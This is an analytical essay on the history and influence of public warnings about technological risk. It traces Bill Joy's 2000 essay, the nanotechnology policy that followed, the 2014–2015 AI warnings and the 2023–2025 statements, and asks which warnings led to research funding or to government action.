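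Joy considered two other ways to avoid a repetition. Humanity could spread into space, but that would leave most people behind, and the same dangers might follow those who left. Or engineers could build defences, such as the nanotechnological "immune system" that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere. He feared such a system would itself be dangerous, because it might attack the living things it was meant to protect.

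The only option Joy saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His best precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder this time, because inspectors would need to see the commercial secrets of many companies. Scientists would also have to follow a strict code of ethics and report colleagues who broke it.

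Joy's immediate request was only for a much larger discussion. He had already raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and had suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up through its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where people meet to discuss arms control. He did not say which research should stop, or describe any research that a worried foundation could fund, whereas FLI described such research in 2015.

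### The replies

The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and other newspapers covered the essay, according to *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005), a history of research on nanotechnology's effects on society. Technology journalists were respectful but doubtful. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called it a "landmark essay" but questioned whether a world of robots was possible in our lifetimes, if at all, citing the relative failure of AI up to then.

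Some technologists welcomed Joy's warning. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, agreed that developers had a duty to consider the effects of their work, though he wanted them to explain the benefits too. Others were hostile. In *Joy to the World*, Virginia Postrel of the magazine *Reason* mocked Joy as a "techno-celebrity" whose message that research must stop was perfect for television. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, recommended her reply to its readers.

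John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the writer Paul Duguid wrote the most thorough reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They thought Joy had "tunnel vision" because he had followed each technology towards its logical end and ignored the governments, courts, customers and protesters who would change its course. They recalled a physicist who in 1940 had predicted household nuclear power and cars with reactors the size of a typewriter.

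Their best example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s both its supporters and opponents thought nothing could stop it. Within a few years companies faced boycotts, lawsuits and new regulations, and one supporter was telling the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead. A modified corn called StarLink had earned its maker less than $1 million in licence fees, but dealing with contaminated crops was costing the company hundreds of millions.

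This is a good argument against Joy's claim that technology was advancing with "no brakes", but a weaker one against warning people, because modified crops ran into trouble largely as a result of campaigners' warnings. Brown and Duguid accepted that it took a loud warning to get people to notice nanotechnology at all. But they worried that Joy had made the danger sound so overwhelming that people would feel helpless or give up civil liberties in the hope of safety.

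They also questioned his picture of replication. Anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did when they improved sanitation to control disease. The first self-replicating machines would probably be fragile and need laboratory conditions. This makes an accidental catastrophe less likely, at least from early machines, but the argument applies less to someone who deliberately designs a hardy germ, which was one of Joy's main fears.

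Brown and Duguid wrote that computer scientists were almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language skills and common sense of a five-year-old. Today's language models have made much of that claim out of date, but it was close to expert opinion in 2000. At a robotics conference at MIT that year, specialists collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. An AI researcher who took what Joy's essay said about AI seriously would have had little support from colleagues.

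Kurzweil's book had helped to start Joy's worry, but Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy. In 2003 he told Congress, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, that nanotechnology was not a single field that anyone could relinquish. He also argued that people had a moral duty to keep developing technology, because it had already relieved so much poverty and disease and could relieve more.

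Scientists who promoted nanotechnology mostly responded to Joy by arguing that self-replicating nanomachines were impossible, so there was nothing to relinquish. Bennett and Sarewitz suspected that scientists kept making this argument because, if such machines were possible, there would be a strong case for stopping some research, which most scientists found unthinkable. They acknowledged that they were speculating, and the technical objections could be right whatever the motive.

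### What Joy did next

Joy began a book about the same dangers but did not publish it. He left Sun in 2003 and became a venture capitalist. In a later TED talk, he discussed using technology to improve education, protect the environment and deal with pandemics. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, thought Joy had moved from pessimism to something like cautious optimism, after critics had denounced him as a Luddite.

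His underlying view seems to have changed less than that. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes him as saying that these uses of technology would not solve the larger problem he had described in *Wired*, because more technology could not solve a problem of managing technology. He spent the following years mainly on investing, while others kept debating his essay.

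### More money for nanotechnology, and more news about it

American politicians greatly increased funding for nanotechnology after Joy's essay, whereas following his advice would have meant slowing it down. Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-agency federal research programme, on 21 January 2000, about two months before the essay came out. Congress was still considering the budget that spring and summer, so opponents of the initiative could have used Joy's arguments.

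McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, found no direct evidence that Joy's concerns influenced the debate that summer. The senators who had doubts worried more about whether the agencies could manage so much new money. Congress approved $465 million, 72% more than the government had spent the year before. By 2004 annual spending was close to $1 billion, so Joy had clearly failed on his main proposal.

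The essay probably did make nanotechnology better known. Bennett and Sarewitz counted how often the word appeared in the popular publications in a large news database. It appeared 183 times in 1999, 423 times in 2000 and more than 1,750 times in 2003. They thought Joy's essay might have been as important a stimulus as the launch of the federal initiative.

That is an informed guess. The initiative and the essay arrived within two months of each other, so yearly totals cannot separate their effects. By 2003, Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots hunt people, was another cause. Much of the coverage was also about laboratory breakthroughs, which universities promoted more actively as funding grew.

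### Research on nanotechnology's effects on society

The US government began funding research on the social and ethical effects of nanotechnology soon after Joy's essay, but it had planned to do so before the essay appeared. Lane and Kalil, who worked on the nanotechnology initiative in Clinton's White House, list "societal implications and workforce education and training" among its five original categories of funding. According to Bennett and Sarewitz, officials were following the example of the Human Genome Project, which had funded research on ethics and law for a decade.

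Joy may have had some influence here through his official position. In 1999 the White House committee he co-chaired recommended research on the social and economic effects of information technology, a recommendation that Bennett and Sarewitz cite as another precedent. If that recommendation mattered, Joy did more for this kind of research as an adviser than through his later warning in *Wired*.

The essay did affect what people discussed. In September 2000 the NSF held a two-day workshop on nanotechnology's effects on society. The resulting book included Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy and a chapter subtitled "Why the Future Needs Us". It also included a paper on the "fear of nanobots" by Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, according to a book passage quoted in *Bill Joy*. Without the essay, officials would probably still have held a workshop, but its participants would have had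 less reason to argue about robots and extinction.

The research itself remained small for several years. The NSF spent about $10 million on it in the first four years, less than 0.4% of the $2.7 billion the government spent on nanotechnology. The Human Genome Project had to spend 5% of its budget on comparable work.

Scholars of science and society had shown almost no interest in nanotechnology before this government funding became available. Bennett and Sarewitz, who belonged to that community, concluded that the funding had created the research area. Joy's essay was free to read and had made the subject famous, yet most academics seem to have waited for grants.

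### The 2003 nanotechnology act

The best evidence that Joy affected policy comes from 2003, when Congress was writing a law to give the nanotechnology programme a permanent basis. On 9 April the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the technology's effects on society. The official briefing, printed in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), described Joy's essay near the start. It said that many experts dismissed his predictions as science fiction, but that "his article did energize a debate" and *Prey* had brought his concerns to a wider public.

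The witnesses included Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, asked them when AI would surpass human intelligence. Their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, according to *House Science Committee*, an NSF summary of the hearing.

Sherman and another Democrat, Chris Bell, then tried to amend the bill to reserve 5% of the research money for studies of social and ethical effects. The committee voted this down but accepted a requirement for annual reports on such work. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reported that the committee had also accepted Sherman's amendment on the implications of "nonhuman intelligence".

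The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President Bush signed in December 2003, requires the federal nanotechnology programme to consider the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Congress also ordered two studies from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The first was on whether manufacturers could use molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures. The second was on whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines in areas including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defences.

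Bennett and Sarewitz, who spoke to the staff who drafted the law, describe its social provisions as a response to the public debate around the time of Joy's essay. But they also found more ordinary causes. Staff had noticed that the Human Genome Project kept its research on ethics too separate from its science. Senate staff also wanted a new research centre because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of the committee's senior Democrat, had a good chance of winning it.

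Many members of Congress were also thinking about other technologies. In the House debate on the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (Congressional Record, 2003), the Texas Democrat Ralph Hall said that some of the concerns seemed closer to science fiction. He was more worried that tiny particles might affect health, and that nanotechnology might lose the public's trust as the nuclear and genetically modified food industries had. The ETC Group, an activist organisation, had written about nanotechnology the year before Joy did, and it too concentrated on health, as well as the environment and who would benefit.

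Congress would therefore probably have included something about social effects if Joy had never written. The references to self-replicating machines and superhuman AI are harder to explain that way, since nobody worried only about toxic particles would have asked for them. They came from ideas that Drexler, Kurzweil, Joy and Crichton had made familiar. It is unclear how much Joy himself contributed. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that warnings from scientists and from writers such as Crichton had prompted Sherman's questions, but it did not mention Joy.

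The law also had lasting results. In August 2004 the NSF invited universities to compete for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, with about $2.6 million a year for five years. In 2005 it chose two, Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Bennett and Sarewitz worked at the first and McCray at the second, so the people who wrote this history had an interest in the new field, though no obvious reason to exaggerate Joy's part in it. This outcome was much milder than relinquishment. Most of the law was about developing nanotechnology faster, for which it authorised $3.7 billion over four years.

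Private groups are weaker evidence of the essay's influence. The Foresight Institute was founded in the 1980s, so the essay could not have prompted it. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the kind of molecular manufacturing Drexler had described, began at the end of 2002, within weeks of the publication of Crichton's *Prey*. Its founding fits a response to the novel at least as well as a response to Joy.

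### AI and the study of human extinction

The effect on AI research seems to have been much smaller. Sherman's clause covered only AI that people might develop with the help of nanotechnology, and Congress set aside no money for it. Some computer scientists did take Joy seriously. Benjamin Kuipers cited the essay in *The End of the World*, a web page that he was still updating in 2005 or later. He called the threat real, said computer scientists had a responsibility to learn about it, and was optimistic that solutions existed.

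His page shows that the essay stayed in circulation, but not that it led to research. Kurzweil, an optimist, may have brought more AI researchers to the subject than Joy did, since Horvitz and Selman's panel and Andrew Davison both mentioned Kurzweil's work.

The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, began in July 2000, a few months after Joy's essay, but the essay is very unlikely to be the reason the institute exists. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about superhuman AI since 1996, and the institute's original aim was to create such AI sooner, which is nearly the opposite of relinquishment. Yudkowsky turned to the dangers afterwards, and Joy could have been one of many influences on that change.

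Bostrom's interest in superintelligence also predated Joy's essay. He published a paper on its arrival in 1998, four years before his influential paper on existential risks. Joy is more likely to have influenced the British astronomer Martin Rees, who discussed Joy's ideas in *Our Final Century*, his 2003 book on the dangers of new technology. In 2012 Rees helped to found CSER, the Cambridge centre that Hawking was advising by 2014. This is the most direct link between Joy's essay and the people behind the later warnings. However, Rees had long been concerned about nuclear weapons, and his discussion of the essay does not show that it persuaded him. Drafts of his book or letters from 2000 to 2003 could show whether Joy changed his mind or only gave him a well-known example.

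## Why some public warnings were followed by research and others were not

AI researchers started little new work after Joy's essay, but AI safety research began to grow within about a year of Hawking's first article. Hawking, Musk and Gates had many advantages over Joy, so it is hard to attribute the difference to any one of them. A better comparison is between two fields that Joy's essay discussed, because much more research followed in nanotechnology than in AI.

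### Joy beside the 2014–2015 warnings

| | Joy on AI (2000) | Joy on nanotechnology (2000) | The 2014–2015 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's standing | Respected engineer, little known to the public | Same | Three world-famous people, none an AI researcher |
| Remedy | Stop some research | Same | Research (the spring article), regulation (Musk) or nothing definite |
| Research agenda | None | Officials already planned to study effects on society | FLI's list of January 2015 |
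| Organisation ready to act | None that shared his aim | National Science Foundation | FLI, CSER, MIRI and FHI |
| Money | None known | About $10 million over four years from a federal programme | $10 million from Musk, $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Support within the field | Very little | Scientists dismissed his main fear, but officials wanted social research | Leading researchers signed the open letter |
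| Visible technical progress | Little | Some laboratory advances | Rapid, through deep learning |
| Research that followed | Almost none | Two university centres from 2005 | 37 grants in 2015 and a small, growing field |

FLI's research list was ready in time for Musk's gift, but it came out nine months after Hawking's first article. Joy kept writing articles and giving talks that year, according to Dixon in *Manifest Technology*, so a lack of persistence does not explain his failure. He had little support from people who had long taken such technologies seriously. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the futurist website Extropy.org, accused him of ignorance of earlier thinking and called relinquishment unrealistic. In 2014, by contrast, people already worried about AI had organised Hawking's article.

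The two columns on Joy are the most useful because the speaker, the essay and the proposed remedy were the same in both fields, so they cannot explain why the results differed. Nanotechnology had a large federal programme with a small share set aside for social research, and AI had nothing similar. The government had planned that research before Joy wrote, so the comparison is better evidence of what new research needs than of what his essay caused. It also suggests that a call to stop research does not always prevent people from funding more of it.

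### The method of difference

Such comparisons use the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the 19th century. If two cases differ in only one respect and have different outcomes, that difference is probably the cause. In an MIT OpenCourseWare example about school lunches, only the student who ate coleslaw fell ill, so the coleslaw probably caused the illness.

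The argument works only if the lunches were otherwise the same. If the sick student had also eaten different fish and drunk different milk, nobody could tell which had caused the illness. Joy's warning about AI differs from the 2014–2015 warnings on all seven points listed above the table's final row. Any one of these differences, or any combination of them, could explain the different outcomes. That leaves 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible explanations, and we cannot tell from two cases which is correct.

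More cases would help, but the method would still depend on four assumptions that Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, considered normally inappropriate for social processes:

- The same conditions always produce the same outcome, so luck plays no part.
- Nobody has measured anything wrongly.
- There is only one cause.
- Causes do not depend on one another.

All four assumptions are doubtful here. Arianna Huffington might have ignored Tegmark's article, and counts of safety papers vary widely with the definition. The last assumption is the most serious problem. Fame may have an effect only when an organisation is ready to use the attention, as Kingdon's theory would predict. In that case it makes little sense to ask whether fame or the organisation was the cause.

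Mill rejected using the method for social science, according to Kurzman (2025). Seawright writes that controlled comparisons have lost standing among researchers, partly because critics consider statistical methods better for finding causes. But statistical methods would need many more warnings than there have been. A few cases can still count against simple rules, such as the rule that expert support is enough to start a new field. The senior researchers on the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 recommended more research, but no new field appeared over the next five years.

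### Hawking, Musk and Gates

Comparing the three men avoids some of these problems. They spoke within nine months of each other, so deep learning had reached much the same stage and the same organisations existed. All three were famous and said that AI could become dangerous, but only Musk paid for a research programme.

The three men's warnings had very different traceable results. Musk's tweet brought him to FLI, which he then funded, and Hawking's article brought Tegmark and Russell together. No known grant or research project began because of Gates's answer on Reddit.

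Gates is the most informative of the three because he could easily have afforded a programme like Musk's. He was as famous as Musk, had a similar worry and praised FLI's grants, but other people paid for them. If fame and concern were enough to start research, his warning should have led to some. It apparently led to none, which suggests that Musk's money mattered more than his remarks.

This argument has two weaknesses. Gates spoke last, after the conference, the open letter and Musk's donation, so there was less left for him to start. The three warnings also weren't independent, since Gates cited Musk and each statement may have made the next seem more respectable. Their combined effect could be larger than any effect traceable to one man, though that would be hard to show.

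### The pause letter of March 2023

Three later statements provide further cases. All had many more signatories than Hawking's article, and AI researchers were prominent among them.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known signatories | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | Hinton, Bengio, Gates, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Trump's former aide Steve Bannon |
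| Demand | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support |
| What followed | No pause, but debate in parliaments | The British prime minister quoted it when he announced a safety institute | Bills in the US and Britain, with no documented link |
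| Main confounders | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The same, plus private meetings with company heads | More powerful models and security incidents |

FLI published the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Besides a pause, the signatories asked for new regulators and public money for safety research. A year later, FLI's director wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that AI companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

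For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter and heard from 37, almost none of whom had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he told them he "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to alert developers, regulators or the public, and one thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, but Struckman and Kupiec collected the replies within about two months, before anyone could be sure that the pause would not happen.

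Tegmark said much the same in September, when he had more reason to redefine success. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. He also linked the letter to hearings in the US Senate.

The evidence that the letter reached the British Parliament is firmer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in a debate on data protection, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. It also calls the arrival of ChatGPT, four months before the letter, a "watershed moment". By early 2023 the program had 100 million monthly users, many of them MPs' constituents, so politicians would probably have debated AI that spring even without the letter.

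Public support did not produce a pause either. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a survey of 2,407 Americans, by a group in the effective altruism movement, in which 59% supported the call for a pause. According to the same paper, a common objection to the 2023 statements was that some of the main signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work.

### The extinction statement and Britain's safety institute

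The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the second statement on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposes no particular law or research programme. Its signatories included Horvitz, who in 2015 had co-written the sceptical reply to the celebrities' warnings, and Kurzweil, who had opposed Joy's remedy.

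Of all these warnings, this one has the clearest documentary link to a government decision. In October 2023 the prime minister quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of such risks, and then announced the world's first AI Safety Institute. If the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates had changed behaviour in the same way, we would expect a dated document citing one of them as a reason for a decision, but nobody has found one.

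The statement looks less decisive in light of earlier government records. Britain had announced a taskforce on large AI models in March 2023 and gave it £100 million on 24 April, five weeks before the statement. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mentions safety but is mostly about economic growth, public services and keeping Britain competitive. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they discussed existential threats, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

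TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He could have seen the statement before it was published, or the sources could have confused two conversations. An email from Downing Street dated before 24 May would settle the question. If Sunak had seen the statement by then, it may have influenced him before the public knew of it.

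In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and redirected the taskforce towards safety. He put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, in charge of the taskforce. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI in 2018, but the change in the taskforce's purpose is harder to explain by earlier plans. It came within weeks of both the meeting and the statement. The same company heads took part in both, so their private advice alone could have prompted the change.

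Something similar happened in nanotechnology after Joy's essay. In both cases a government had committed money before the warning, and the warning may have affected how officials spent it. Neither Joy nor the pause letter's signatories got the halt they asked for. Britain's institute did become a substantial new source of safety research, and TIME reported that its budget was about ten times that of its American counterpart.

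Sunak's reason also matters because he cited developers and experts, who had inside knowledge of the technology. The earlier warnings had no comparable effect on British policy. The Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in its 2018 report, more than three years after Hawking's BBC interview, and judged the real risks to be "far more mundane", as Ritchie and colleagues record. The change of speakers could explain this difference, but ChatGPT could explain it equally well, because by 2023 ministers could try the technology for themselves.

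### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

FLI's third statement had the most varied signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that they included five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and actors. Russell and Wilczek, two of Hawking's three co-authors from 2014, also signed. In a poll that FLI released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

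Legislators proposed similar bans less than a year later. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The documents do not show a connection between FLI's 2025 statement and Sanders and Casar's bill. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention the statement. They propose a permanent ban, whereas the statement's signatories wanted one that could end when two conditions were met. Sanders and Casar also define superintelligence more broadly, to include systems that only match human abilities across many tasks. The statement may still have influenced them, since legislators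 often adapt ideas.

Greg Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, had a more recent reason to act. Common Dreams reported that he had led dozens of legislators in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents, and that he called the OpenAI incident unprecedented. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI backed the bill and was working with legislators in other countries, according to Pinsent Masons. Its lobbying explains the bill more directly than a list of famous names does.

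The number of signatures does not predict a statement's effect. More than 8,000 people signed the 2015 open letter, more than 30,000 the pause letter, and 134,015 the superintelligence statement, according to the Future of Life Institute. The 2015 letter had the fewest signatures, but it is the only one of the three that a funder is known to have cited as a reason for supporting research. It also came with a list of projects that a funder could pay for.

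### Whether fame was necessary in 2015

Someone could argue that the research could not have grown without famous speakers. The field was still tiny after about a decade of argument by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and it began to grow quickly after Hawking and Musk spoke.

A warning from a famous person could make it easier for researchers to raise the subject with each other. A researcher who worries privately may say nothing because she expects her colleagues to think her a crank. If they keep quiet for the same reason, none of them learns that the others agree. Speaking up is easier once everyone has heard the same warning and knows that the others have heard it too. The Center for AI Safety gave a similar aim for its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures take severe risks seriously.

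This is a reasonable account of how public statements work, but it supports the open letter better than the celebrities' warnings. A computer scientist would learn very little about her colleagues from hearing that Hawking was worried, and much more from seeing Russell's and Dietterich's signatures. The history before 2014 is also ambiguous, because deep learning made its major advances between the 2009 panel and the Puerto Rico conference, and Selman credited deep learning with changing researchers' minds.

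The opposing argument is that an expert letter and a donor would have been enough without famous speakers, since researchers have changed institutions' decisions without them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how 50 researchers boycotted a South Korean university in April 2018 over a suspected autonomous weapons project. The university soon promised not to work on such weapons. That same month, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military contract, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Campaigners had put autonomous weapons on the agenda of an international arms-control forum by late 2013, before any of the 2014–2015 warnings.

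Belfield attributes such successes to AI researchers' shared culture and to employers' need for their scarce skills. He worked at CSER, which belonged to this community, so he may have been inclined to credit it. His examples also differ from the events of 2015 because a boycott can stop a project with little money, while a new research field needs salaries for years.

In 2015, however, there were donors. Tallinn paid for the conference, which, along with the letter, helped persuade Open Philanthropy that the subject was worth funding. Even without the warnings, the conference, the letter and Open Philanthropy could plausibly have led to a funded field.

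Without the tweet, FLI might have reached Musk later or failed to interest him, and that field might have been smaller in 2015 and 2016. But Open Philanthropy, which had wondered whether his gift left much for another donor to do, might have provided some of the money itself.

The argument that experts and a donor made the difference is therefore stronger, provided the researchers would have come to Puerto Rico without the publicity. FLI's invitations and the replies from autumn 2014 could show whether they would have. If several people accepted because Hawking or Musk had made the subject respectable, the warnings contributed to the letter that later persuaded Open Philanthropy. If they accepted because Russell asked them or because of recent progress in AI, the letter would probably have had the same leading signatories without the warnings.
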